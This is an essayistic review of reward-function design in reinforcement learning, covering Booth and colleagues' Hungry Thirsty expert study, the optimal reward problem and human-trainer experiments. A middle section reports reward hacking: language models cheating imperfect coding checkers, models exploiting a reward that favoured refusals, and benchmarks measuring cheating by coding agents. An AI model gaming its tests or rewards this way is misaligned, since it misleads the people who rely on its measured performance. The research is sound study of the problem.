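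The 107 rewards partly address this, since people wrote them and the worst had been removed. Agreement on them was no better, except between PPO and A2C. But those comparisons changed the whole algorithm, and similar, fairly good rewards are also harder to rank reliably.

The learning-rate result seems to me the most informative of the ten, because the learning rate changes only how the agent learns and the rankings still barely agreed. Some disagreement is inevitable when the discount factor changes, since that changes what the agent is trying to maximise. It is unclear how much of these results carries over to other tasks. Hungry Thirsty has four reward numbers and a few hundred states, and Booth and colleagues list the single domain as a limitation.

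### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues had already argued in 2009 that the reward should depend on the learner. They define the best reward for an agent A as

r* = argmax E[F(h)]

where h is the history that A produces while learning with reward r in an environment drawn from some set, F scores that history by the designer's measure, and the maximum runs over all the rewards available. The agent is part of the definition. If a different agent has a different best reward, that is what the theory predicts, and nobody has made a mistake.

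Their second experiment, which used boxes instead of water, shows how much the best reward can differ from the goal. Two boxes stand in corners of a grid. A closed box always contains food, but the agent has to open it and eat on the next step, before the food escapes. In one condition no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps, so no behaviour could score. Singh and colleagues searched about 54,000 rewards. The best one made opening boxes attractive in itself, so agents practised during the first half and collected food at a steady rate as soon as it appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning at step 10,000.

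Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, claim that a separate reward helps when it compensates for the limits of the learner. In one experiment, a simulated bird that can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. If the worm is further away than that, a reward for eating gives the bird no reason to prefer one direction, so it wanders at random. Adding a reward for actions it has not taken recently makes it search systematically.

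The benefit depended on how far ahead the bird could plan. With no planning, it acted randomly whatever the reward. With eight or more steps of planning, it could always see the worm, and no other reward could improve on the designer's. With one to seven steps, the added reward helped a lot, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that for an agent without limits, the designer's goal is always good enough.

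In another experiment, the bird plans perfectly but cannot tell two squares in a dark room apart. It keeps entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model of the world predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other. When rewarded only for eating, it ate 0.014 worms per step. With a reward that also penalised places it could not predict, it walked the long way round and ate 0.090 worms per step, almost the best possible.

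These experiments also provide some evidence that rewards can transfer. A rounded version of the dark-room reward worked nearly as well in a different grid, where a large fan blew the bird away from the worm. In a standard control problem, where a Q-learner has to swing up a two-jointed arm, Sorg and colleagues found that approximately the same reward was best at every resolution they tried for the learner's value estimates. That reward was the height of the arm's tip, and its obvious physical meaning may be why it worked across these settings.

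*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, a follow-up by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, calls the search for such rewards the optimal reward problem. Sutton and Barto advise in their textbook that a reward should communicate what you want achieved, but, as Booth and colleagues point out, they make an exception in one of their own example agents by adding a bonus for actions it has not tried for a while.

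### When fitting a reward to a learner is a mistake

Both papers report that the best reward depends on the learner, but they disagree about whether this is a problem. I think most of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what the reward is for.

Someone who wants one working agent can overfit the reward to it, as long as they judge the result by the task metric. They should expect some extra work to tune the reward again if they change the algorithm, the settings or the length of training.

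Tuning a reward to one algorithm can mislead a researcher who is comparing two. Suppose they tune the reward until an algorithm with a new component learns well, then remove the component and find that performance drops. Booth and colleagues note that this drop may only mean that the reward was tuned to the version with the component. It is worse if the researcher also measures success with the tuned reward, because then there is no independent score that could reveal the problem.

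Booth and colleagues recommend, as Knox and colleagues did, keeping the reward that defines the task separate from the one used for training, and tuning only the second. For a fair comparison, each algorithm should get a similar amount of reward tuning. This takes a lot more computing, which is presumably why few people do it. Methods that automatically choose a reward first and then optimise everything else around it may also miss the best combination, since it may involve a reward that looked mediocre in the first stage.

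This question matters for automated reward design, in which a language model writes several reward functions, the system trains an agent with each, and the language model revises the most successful ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes how one such system, Eureka, designed rewards for a simulated robot arm that has to press a button. Eight rewards produced agents with success rates from 0% to 89%, and Eureka kept the best one. All eight agents had trained with PPO for a million steps, so Eureka selected the reward that worked best with PPO at that length of training.

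The same paper tested 30 choices that people make when they build such systems, in nine tasks. Only four clearly helped, and the rest, including many of the paper's own ideas, had small or inconclusive effects. These results concern methods for finding rewards, so they don't directly show that the rewards themselves fail to transfer. But they come from simulated robot tasks, which are much less like toy problems than Hungry Thirsty is.

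### A flawed reward and a more capable learner

Sorg and colleagues predict that the benefit of departing from the designer's goal shrinks as the learner improves, but they did not study the harm that a wrong reward can do to a strong learner. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed rewards, which they call proxies, for four simulated tasks. They then trained increasingly capable agents on each proxy and scored them on a true reward.

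Some proxies gave the wrong weight to something the designer cared about. Others measured the wrong quantity, such as average traffic speed instead of commuting time. One measured the right kind of quantity, but over too small an area.

| Task | What the true reward measures | Flaw in the proxy | True reward falls with a larger network | Abrupt shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Short commutes, gentle driving | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
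| Traffic control | Same | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic control | Same | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic control | Same | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID restrictions | Balance of economic, health and political costs | Health cost too small | No | No |
| COVID restrictions | Same | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
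| Riverraid, an Atari game | Points, with smooth movement | Too little weight on movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Points | Pays for surviving without shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Low expected cost of treatment | Medical risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

The clearest failure involves cars merging onto a highway. The agent controls some of the cars, the simulator drives the rest as humans would, and the proxy rewards high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slows traffic a little. Above a certain network size, agents instead learned to stop their cars on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, so the average speed rose, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck there. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition. These transitions are worrying because results from smaller networks don't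 show that they are coming.

They also varied the agents' capability in other ways. Finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward in the traffic task about the same but lowered the true reward. More testing for infection, which gave the COVID agent better information, lowered the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although a larger network had not lowered it.

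Pan and colleagues collected 30 trajectories from each agent and compared the written reward with the task metric. In most cases the two were strongly and positively correlated, but the agents still exploited the difference. A designer who checks that the two measures rise and fall together in ordinary runs could easily miss the problem.

Pan and colleagues wrote the proxies to be flawed, so five failures in nine should not be read as a failure rate. Two of the five are debatable. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and the average level of restriction low. This counts as a failure because imposing rules before people see much illness is politically damaging. In the insulin case, the larger network gave patients more insulin and lowered their medical risk, which many patients would prefer. This counts as a failure because the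 treatment cost more than the emergency visits it prevented.

As a remedy, they tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their choices with those of a trusted agent. The best detector varied from task to task, and every detector did little better than guessing on at least one task.

### Later tests with language models

The worry in 2022 was that larger models would exploit flawed rewards more. The evidence since then is mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), which agrees with Pan and colleagues, describes language models trained on coding tasks with an imperfect automatic checker. A model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up cheating the checker 8% of the time, while models with 7 to 8 billion did so 45% to 50% of the time.

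*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. The models in the study answered questions about images and had to decide whether each question was safe to answer, and they were trained with a reward that strongly favoured refusing. A larger model judged which answers exploited the reward, and the share that did fell from 42.6% for a model with 2 billion parameters to 18.3% for one with 32 billion. Even so, the judge rated the largest model's answers worse than those it gave before this training in 54.9% of cases.

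In the same paper, Yao and colleagues come closest to repeating the experiment of Booth and colleagues with modern learners. They trained language models with three algorithms, using an extreme reward that gave +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else.

| Algorithm | Share of exploiting answers, 2 billion parameters | Share of exploiting answers, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
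| GRPO | 48–53% across all sizes tested | 48–53% across all sizes tested |
| RLOO | 67–68% across all sizes tested | 67–68% across all sizes tested |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 45.5% |

DAPO was about as bad as RLOO with the small model and the best of the three with the larger one. Here too, results with one learner were a poor guide to results with another. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when the reward is unreliable. But GRPO was also the slowest to raise its reward with the small model, so some of its apparent resistance may be due to its not having optimised as far.

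Comparisons of finished models are weaker evidence, because nobody trained those models on the test's reward while changing only their size. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that stronger models did about as well as weaker ones on visible tests and much better on hidden tests, so the gap that indicates cheating was smaller, though never zero. *EvilGenie* (2025), another coding-agent benchmark, found less cheating among Anthropic's more capable reasoning models, but higher rates for OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 on ambiguous problems, of which there were only nine. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) declines to infer any general effect of scale from such comparisons.

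One likely reason for the conflict is that greater capability helps an agent do the task properly as well as cheat. In the merging example, stopping the cars earned more reward than driving as intended could, so a better learner would end up stopping them if it found that strategy. A coding agent that writes a correct program passes all the visible tests anyway, so a stronger one has less to gain by cheating. This does not explain the result of Yao and colleagues, whose reward favoured the wrong behaviour at every model size, unless the larger models would have learned that behaviour with more training. It is safest for designers to assume that a reward checked with one learner must be checked again with a stronger one.

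## Watching experts design a reward

A program generated most of the rewards in those experiments, so the results show what can go wrong with a tuned reward but not how often designers make mistakes. To study designers, Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners about their most recent reward function and watched 30 people design a reward for Hungry Thirsty.

### What 24 practitioners reported

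The respondents came from the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies and from two US research universities. All had designed a reward function in the past year. Half had most recently designed one for a robotics task, and eight for a gridworld. They could give more than one answer to each question.

| Question | Answers, with the number of respondents out of 24 |
|---|---|
| How did you write the first version? | Intuition about how the agent would learn (15), someone else's reward function (15), knowledge of how the agent should behave (13), a performance objective for the task (10), learning from demonstrations (6), a goal region (1) |
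| Did you shape it? | Yes (15), no (6), don't know (1), other (2) |
| Did you refine it by trial and error? | Yes (22), no (2) |
| How did you judge each version? | Watching the trained agent (18), plotting a performance metric (15), watching the agent during training (12), plotting the return (6), scoring example trajectories (2) |
| Did the trained agent behave badly? | It stopped improving, so I changed the reward (13). It stopped improving, so I changed the algorithm or its settings (11). It used a loophole, so I changed the reward (7). No (4) |

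The 22 who used trial and error are the 92% that Knox mentions. Their approach matches the methods that eight teams of driving researchers described to Knox and colleagues.

Only ten respondents started from a performance objective, as textbooks recommend. Fifteen started from someone else's reward function, so a reward tuned to one laboratory's learner can easily end up in other laboratories' experiments. Thirteen changed the reward because the agent had stopped improving. Knox and colleagues would allow that change only in a separate shaping reward, but the survey had no question about whether respondents kept one.

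Seven respondents had closed a loophole. This fits Knox and colleagues' suspicion that published driving rewards contain few obvious loopholes because designers have already found and fixed them. Only two respondents scored example trajectories, even though that check exposed most of the bad driving rewards without any training.

The survey is small, and its respondents volunteered for a chance to win a $15 prize and answered from memory. It is decent evidence that trial and error is common in these places, but it cannot show whether the finished reward functions were good.

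### An hour with the gridworld

For the observation study, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four US research universities, after two pilot sessions. Seventeen were PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five research master's students and one a postdoctoral researcher. To count as experts, they needed to have done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth. Some may therefore never have designed a reward for a real project.

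Each participant received $40 for a one-hour session. Participants worked in a programming notebook that described Hungry Thirsty and the agent's goal, which was to eat as much as possible. They chose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, trained an agent, looked at the result and tried again. They talked aloud throughout, while a researcher took notes and occasionally asked what they were trying to do. Booth and colleagues randomized whether the reward or the algorithm came first in the notebook, to avoid pushing people towards adjusting the reward.

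The reward again consisted of four numbers, one each for being both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Participants could set each number between −1 and 1, and some mentioned a separate scaling factor, which would explain final rewards as large as [−5, 15, 5, 100].

During training, the notebook plotted the task metric for each run, the return from the participant's own reward, and a map of where the agent spent its time. Participants could use these plots to notice a bad reward, because the return would rise while the task metric stayed low.

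After 55 minutes, participants submitted the best configuration they had tried. Booth and colleagues promised to train a new agent with each submission and to pay an extra $10 to the ten people whose agents scored highest over all of training.

All but two participants tried more than one reward function, and the average was 4.1. Almost everyone (97%) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward. Booth and colleagues take this as a sign that experts tend to shape rewards even when they don't need to.

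That seems right, but the bonus gave participants a reason to shape their rewards. Scores accumulated over training, so an agent that learned faster scored higher even if it ended up no better than the others. Shaping was reasonable to try, but it probably lowered scores for anyone using PPO or A2C. When Booth and colleagues later compared 107 of the participants' rewards, the plain task metric did best with both algorithms. Some of those rewards also gave the agent no real hints. For example, [−1, −1, 10, 10] is the task metric on a different scale and has the same best policy.

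### Valid in the easy layout, invalid in the hard one

Booth and colleagues checked whether each submitted reward was valid, meaning that the behaviour that maximises it also scores best on the task metric. They used value iteration, which calculates a nearly optimal policy from complete knowledge of the environment, so a finding that a reward was invalid can't be explained by an agent having too little time to learn.

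They ran value iteration once with the submitted reward and once with the sparse reward, then tested both policies on the same 100 runs. The submitted reward counted as valid for a layout if the two policies had the same score on the task metric.

| Grid | Participants | Valid with food and water in adjacent corners | Valid with food and water in opposite corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
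| 4 × 4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

The first 12 participants struggled with the larger grid, so Booth and colleagues switched to the smaller one for the rest. The larger grid also produced fewer rewards that were valid when food and water were in opposite corners. That is plausible because food and water can be 16 steps apart in the larger grid, compared with nine in the smaller one, but with so few participants the difference could be chance.

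Participants had some opportunity to notice the problem. Food and water moved to new random corners each time they trained an agent, and a third of the possible placements put them in opposite corners. Someone who trained four agents had about a 20% chance of never seeing such a placement. But an agent that fails to eat because its reward is wrong looks much the same as one that hasn't learned yet, so participants who did see food and water in opposite corners may have misread the agent's failure.

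Two features of the test make the 47% harder to interpret. First, value iteration used the discount factor each participant had chosen, so the test evaluates the reward and discount factor together. A low discount factor can turn a good reward into a bad one, as it did in the computational experiments. Second, the two policies had to score the same, so a reward whose best policy eats slightly less often fails just like one whose best policy never eats. Participants were also trying to train a good agent, and they earned nothing extra for a reward that worked in every layout.

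### Why participant P23's reward fails

Participant P23 submitted the reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which gives a small penalty when both needs are unmet, half a point when one is met and a full point when both are. Booth and colleagues report that this sensible-looking reward is valid when food and water are in adjacent corners. When they are in opposite corners, the best policy under it keeps the agent hungry but not thirsty.

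They don't work out why, but a rough calculation, which is not from their paper, shows the same problem as with the half-point hint [0, 0.5, 1, 1]. It again assumes that moves never fail, ignores discounting and uses the shortest and longest distances on the 4 × 4 grid, three and nine steps. It compares two policies by their average reward per step from one drink to the next.

If the agent stays at the water, it is not thirsty for ten steps on average after each drink. It earns 0.5 on each of those steps and −0.05 on the one step when it is thirsty and drinks again. That totals 4.95 over 11 steps, or 0.45 per step.

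Now suppose the agent walks to the food. Walking there doesn't reduce its reward at first, because it earns 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty wherever it is. If it becomes thirsty on the way, it has to turn back without eating, so it reaches the food with probability 0.9³ = 0.73 from three steps away and 0.9⁹ = 0.39 from nine.

Once the agent arrives, it can eat for ten more steps on average before it becomes thirsty. On nine of those steps it earns 1.0 instead of 0.5. On the tenth, it becomes thirsty just after eating and earns 0.5 instead of −0.05. Eating therefore earns an extra 9 × 0.5 + 0.55 = 5.05 on a successful trip. The agent then has to walk back thirsty, earning −0.05 per step.

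| | Stay at the water | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of eating | 0% | 73% | 39% |
| Extra reward from eating, on average | 0 | 3.68 | 1.96 |
| Thirsty steps, including the drink | 1 | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| Reward from one drink to the next | 4.95 | 8.50 | 6.60 |
| Steps from one drink to the next | 11 | 13.7 | 17.1 |
| **Reward per step** | **0.45** | **0.62** | **0.39** |

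When the food is three steps away, the agent earns 0.62 per step on the round trip, compared with 0.45 at the water. When the food is nine steps away, it earns only 0.39 per step on the trip. A single trip still yields more reward than a single stay at the water, 6.60 against 4.95, but it takes about six more steps, in which the agent could have earned another 2.7 at the water. On these assumptions, the two policies earn the same reward per step when the food is between six and seven steps away.

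The order in which a designer ranks the four situations does not determine whether the reward works. For example, [−0.05, 0.4, 0.5, 1.0] and [−0.05, 0.3, 0.5, 1.0] rank the situations in the same order. With food nine steps away, the agent earns 0.36 per step at the water and 0.35 on the trip under the first reward, so it should stay. Under the second, it earns 0.27 at the water and 0.31 on the trip, so it should go. A designer would find it very hard to tell these two rewards apart by thinking about which situations are good.

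P23 seems to have understood the problem, yet made an invalid submission. Booth and colleagues quote P23 explaining that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty is a mistake, because the agent would collect reward at the water instead of looking for food. The paper does not report when P23 said this. Participants could submit any configuration they had tried, so P23 may have chosen one whose agent had happened to train in an easy layout.

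### How much of the tuning was overfitting

Booth and colleagues also asked whether participants had overfitted their rewards, meaning that they chose one that does worse than an alternative across a wider range of learners. They considered the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout. They trained ten agents for each combination of these people's rewards and three algorithms (DDQN, PPO and A2C), using standard settings. They counted a participant as having overfitted if any reward the participant had rejected beat the final choice by 20,000 points or more on any algorithm.

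By this measure, 15 of the 22 (68%) had overfitted. Participant P20, for example, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. Divided by 100, the submitted reward is [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is not very different in shape from the first, so its large scale may have stopped DDQN from learning. The submitted reward also had one of the widest gaps between PPO and A2C, so it probably worked far better with one of them.

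The 68% figure seems too high to take literally. The threshold of 20,000 points over 5,000 runs is only four steps without hunger in each 200-step run, and averages over ten agents are much noisier than that. In the computational experiments, one reward's average with DDQN fell by more than four times the threshold when Booth and colleagues trained new agents. That reward stood out partly because its first score was unusually high, so the typical error is smaller, but the typical error could still easily exceed 20,000 points.

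The rule also gave a typical participant about nine chances to fail, since there were about three rejected rewards and three algorithms. Losing a single comparison counted as overfitting, so some people would have been counted even if all their rewards had been equally good.

In an appendix, Booth and colleagues use a less sensitive rule, which averages each reward's score over the three algorithms before comparing rewards. Under this rule, 11 of 24 participants (46%) overfit. One of them, P28, submitted a reward that averaged 8,793 after rejecting one that averaged 35,367.

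Neither rule uses the participant's own algorithm and settings, which Booth and colleagues discarded for this test. By their definition, an overfit reward beats the alternative under the algorithm and settings the designer tuned it with and loses under others, but they measured only whether it loses under others. A participant who picked the worse reward, perhaps because one agent happened to train well with it, would therefore count as overfitting. This quite likely happened, because each agent takes minutes to train and participants usually had time for only a few.

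The safest reading is that many participants discarded a reward that would have worked better with a different learner. This matters if other people will reuse the reward, but less for the participants, who were trying to win a bonus with one learner of their choice.

### What participants said while they worked

Booth and colleagues analysed the session transcripts with thematic analysis, a method for finding patterns in what people say. They wrote a short summary of every statement, then condensed the 990 summaries into 212 narrow themes and those themes into 10 broad ones.

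In the transcripts, participants used six strategies and often switched between them. Some relied on folklore, like P25, who had "heard that reward scaling is pretty important". Some reasoned from the task, like P27, who wanted a large scaling factor because the agent might see little food. Others relied on intuition, tested a hypothesis, used trial and error, or chose at random.

Half the participants pointed out an error in their reward at least once before changing it. P5 noticed that a heavy penalty for being hungry and thirsty would also punish the agent on its way back to the water. That is a good reason to change a reward, and the kind of reasoning Knox and colleagues want from trial and error. Others changed numbers with much less reason. P28 gave the worst situation −1 and the best 1, decided that being only hungry deserved −0.25, and chose an arbitrary small value for being only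 thirsty.

Like P28, participants in 83% of the sessions set rewards by deciding how good each situation was in itself. Booth and colleagues call this myopic because it ignores how rewards add up over a run. Only 30% of participants mentioned accumulation or how often the agent would visit a situation. Booth and colleagues conclude that this neglect was the main cause of the invalid rewards.

P25, their clearest example, ranked the situations, decided that being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger, and submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. By the same arithmetic as for P23, with food nine steps away, staying at the water earns about 0.18 per step, while the round trip loses about 0.08. With food three steps away, the trip earns more, 0.32 per step against 0.18. P25's ranking also contains a separate mistake, since the task metric counts only hunger.

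The link between myopic thinking and invalid rewards is plausible, but the percentages do not establish it. About 25 participants rated situations one by one, and 16 submitted rewards that were invalid in the hard layout. Even if all 16 were among the 25, about nine people who worked myopically submitted a valid reward. P23, who talked about accumulation, submitted an invalid one. Participants thinking aloud can also consider something without mentioning it, and one passing remark counts as much as a consistent approach.

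The notebook may also have encouraged the habit. Experts had to enter one number for each of four situations, and the natural way to do that is to rate how good each situation is. A designer who writes code for a robot has to decide what to measure, and might think differently. However, the form does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the driving audit found what looks like the same mistake in rewards that nobody wrote by filling in a form. In most of those papers, a reward for moving accumulated at every step, while the penalty for a crash applied once.

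### How close the study comes to real work

Participants had an hour, while a designer on a real project may have weeks. More time would probably let people catch errors like P23's, since training in a few hard layouts would show an agent stuck at the water. But they could also do more tuning with a single learner, so the extra time might not reduce overfitting.

Participants also had an exact measure of success, and the notebook plotted it for them. Booth and colleagues list this as a limitation, since such a measure is often hard to write down. Their test of validity depends on having one, so they could not have run the same study on driving, where Knox and colleagues struggled to define even progress along a route. Designers without a reliable task metric can't see when the return is rising but real performance is not, so they may do worse than these participants. But designers may also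 be more careful when more than a $10 bonus depends on the reward.

Hungry Thirsty differs from most practical tasks too. It has only four numbers to set, and the difficulty lies entirely in how they add up. Myopic rewards might cause fewer problems on a task with a clear goal and a natural way to measure progress. The 53% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many real reward functions are invalid. The study does show that it is not rare for people trained in reinforcement learning to write an invalid reward for a tiny task whose goal they know.

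Language models now do some of this work too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that extra rounds of revision bring diminishing returns. It suggests that this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, so later rounds mainly adjust the weights and rarely change the structure. Booth and colleagues' participants did something similar with their four numbers. In many of these systems, a person still has to define success by supplying the score used to choose the best reward.

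### People who give rewards by hand

Researchers had already seen people ignore accumulation when teaching an agent by pressing keys. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied people who watched an agent and pressed one key to reward it and another to punish it. A program learned to predict the trainer's reward for each state and action, and the agent used those predictions as its reward function.

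They noticed that earlier work on this kind of teaching had used low discount factors, mostly between 0 and 0.9, while researchers who program their rewards rarely go below 0.9. With a discount factor of 0, the agent takes the action it expects the trainer to approve of most. With a discount factor near 1, it plans ahead to collect as much approval as possible.

Planning ahead causes trouble for agents because trainers give more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone found that, of 46 people who had taught agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 gave more reward than punishment and one gave equal amounts. Even trainers whose agents played Tetris very badly gave mostly reward. If the rewards around a loop add up to more than zero, an agent can keep collecting them, while reaching the goal ends both the run and the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loop that gives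 an average reward of 0.5 per step is worth about 50, which can easily be more than the trainer gives for reaching the goal.

They first tested this with predictions learned from 19 of the car trainers. All 19 agents had the worst possible score when the discount factor was 1, and 18 did when it was 0.99. But the trainers had taught agents with a discount factor of 0, and they might have given different rewards to an agent that planned ahead. So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which 42 people recruited online taught a simulated robot to find water in a small grid. The robot's discount factor was 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and the trainer saw its behaviour while teaching it.

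Success again fell as the discount factor rose. Trainers noticed that something was wrong and changed their feedback, and at discount factors of 0.99 and 1 most of them gave more punishment than reward. But 35 of the 42 trainers gave rewards that contained at least one loop with a positive total, including half of those who had mostly punished.

Choosing a low discount factor avoids the loops, but an agent that looks only one step ahead can learn the trainer's preferred route without learning what the route is for. Knox and Stone got around this by sending the robot back to the start when it reached the goal instead of ending the run, so that reaching the goal no longer cut off future reward. Agents with a discount factor of 0.99 then learned about as well as those with low discount factors. When the researchers blocked the usual path after training, 9 of the 19 successful agents with a discount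 factor of 0.99 still found the goal, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values.

Booth and colleagues see the same myopia in their experts as in these untrained teachers. Each number in P23's reward, like those in the trainers' rewards, looks reasonable until the agent can collect it again and again. But the fix that worked for the robot, making the rewards less positive, would not help P23. Hungry Thirsty always lasts 200 steps, so eating does not stop the agent from collecting more reward, and subtracting the same amount from all four rewards would not change the best policy.

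Another explanation for the trainers' behaviour is that they use rewards to tell the agent which actions are correct, not to give it something to maximise. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a dog, Fido, whose owner wants him to walk along a path to the house. She gives him a biscuit for every step in the right direction. If Fido takes the biscuit as a sign that the step was correct, he learns the path. If he only wants biscuits, he should walk back and forth forever, since he gets one every time he steps forward.

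Ho and colleagues describe a learner that treats feedback as a sign in terms of probabilities. The learner considers each policy π that the teacher might have in mind and updates its belief after each piece of feedback fᵢ on an action aᵢ in state sᵢ:

P(π | history) ∝ P(π) × ∏ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π)

The last term is the probability that a teacher with that goal would give that feedback. A biscuit for a step forward makes policies that include the step more likely, but the formula doesn't add up the biscuits. Loops that would ruin a learner that maximises the total therefore cause this one no problem. Teachers who create such loops and leave them in probably mean the biscuits as signals of what they want.

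Ho and colleagues ran three sets of experiments in which people taught virtual dogs. The participants gave feedback first on separate actions, then on a dog that improved according to a script, and finally on dogs that learned from the feedback, treating it either as a reward or as a signal. In all three, participants had a strong bias towards using rewards and punishments as signals. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found similar evidence from people on the receiving end, who expected a harmless punishment that sends a message to work as well as a harmful one.

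This could explain why experts rate situations one by one. Perhaps P25 was describing the task to the agent as one would to a person, using the numbers to show which situations matter. But the comparison has limits, because Booth and colleagues' participants had studied reinforcement learning, chose the learning algorithm themselves, and knew that the agent would maximise a sum of rewards.

Participants may also have understood this but been unable to work out the consequences. Lowering one number in P23's reward from 0.5 to 0.3 reverses the best policy in the hard layout, and nobody can see that without a calculation. P23's remark about the water supports this explanation, but the fact that 70% never mentioned accumulation fits the idea that people were thinking about the reward in the wrong way. The study can't distinguish the two explanations because none of the five questions at the end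 of each session asked participants to predict what behaviour their reward would favour. The difference matters for anyone who wants to help, because an explanation of how reward works is useful to designers who misunderstand it, but those who can't work out the consequences need a program to calculate them.

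## Controlled trials of aids for reward designers

Four studies gave people a program that helps with designing or choosing rewards, and compared the results with what people achieved with less help or none. The main aim was to show that the aids work, but the comparison groups are just as informative because they show how much a designer can tell without help.

### Choosing between two finished rewards

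In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between rewards instead of writing them. All 11 had done research on reinforcement learning, and three had used it at work. The researchers told the practitioners that they were helping a domain expert, someone who knows the task but not necessarily reinforcement learning. The practitioners saw 12 clips of an agent in Hungry Thirsty, in an order presented as the expert's preference but actually taken from the task metric.

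Participants then saw two rewards at a time and picked the one that better matched the expert's preferences. They made four choices with only the rewards and the ranked clips, four with a score for each reward, and four with the score and a plot comparing the rankings. To decide which reward in each pair was better, the researchers trained agents with three simple algorithms, including Q-learning, under 18 combinations of settings each.

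Without the score, participants picked the better reward 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Six of the 11 (55%) did no better than chance, while at least three were right every time. Four choices per person give little information about individuals, though, so the low average is more reliable than the individual results. Someone who picks the better reward 65% of the time would still get two or fewer out of four right in 44% of sessions. Among eleven such people, about five would do no better than chance, close to the six observed. The data therefore don't establish that only some practitioners can read rewards.

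It is low even though the differences within pairs were large. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained with the worse reward averaged one or two steps without hunger out of 200, against 30 to 52 for the better one. In all 12 pairs, the worse reward also gave more than the better one for being hungry but not thirsty. P23 made this mistake in the earlier study, and a participant who knew to avoid it could have chosen correctly every time.

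One of the losing rewards, [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1], appears in four pairs and is harder to judge. By the same rough arithmetic as for P23, an agent earns about 0.18 per step under this reward if it stays at the water and about 0.28 if it goes for food nine steps away. The reward favours eating even in the hardest layout, yet agents trained with it hardly ever ate. They probably settled for the steady 0.2 at the water before they discovered the larger reward for eating. A designer judging a reward has to predict both which behaviour it favours and whether the learner will find that behaviour.

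P2, who got every choice right without the score, still wrote that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". P8 noted that the clips contained all the necessary information but would be hard and slow to work through on paper. Both remarks suggest that the calculation was harder than the idea of reward.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The score in this study is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward ranks trajectories in the order a person prefers. It is calculated as tau-b, the measure that Booth and colleagues used to compare rankings of rewards:

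σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P counts the pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q counts the pairs they rank in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ counts the pairs tied only for the person.

The ranking can include gambles as well as single trajectories. Muslimani and colleagues use the driving example from Knox's lecture, including the car that crashes on one trip in ten.

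| Outcome | Return | Order under the reward | Order a person would probably choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Arrives on nine trips in ten, crashes on the other | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four outcomes make six pairs. The two orders agree on five of them and differ on whether the risky car should stay parked. There are no ties, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

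The coefficient counts every disagreement equally, however serious. With these four outcomes, a reward that ranked a crash above staying parked, as most of the audited driving rewards did, would order two of the six pairs differently from the person and score (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. A reward can therefore have a positive coefficient and still be unsafe.

Computing the coefficient requires only someone's preferences, not training or a correct reward to compare against. Multiplying a reward by a positive factor doesn't change the coefficient. That makes sense for measuring what a reward favours, but it means designers can't use the coefficient to detect problems with scale, which may have stopped DDQN from learning with P20's reward in the earlier study.

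Participants picked the better reward 93% of the time when the screen showed the coefficient and 95% when it also showed the plot. Both improvements were statistically significant. The average mental workload rating, on a seven-point scale, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient alone and 1.83 with both. The time for four choices fell from 11 minutes to about six, but this difference was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

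The study's design made some of this improvement likely, because the task metric both produced the expert's ranking and determined which choice counted as correct. A participant could do very well by picking the reward with the higher number, without understanding either reward. Ten of the 11 participants said that the aids improved their understanding, but this is only their impression.

### Tuning eight weights for a lunar lander

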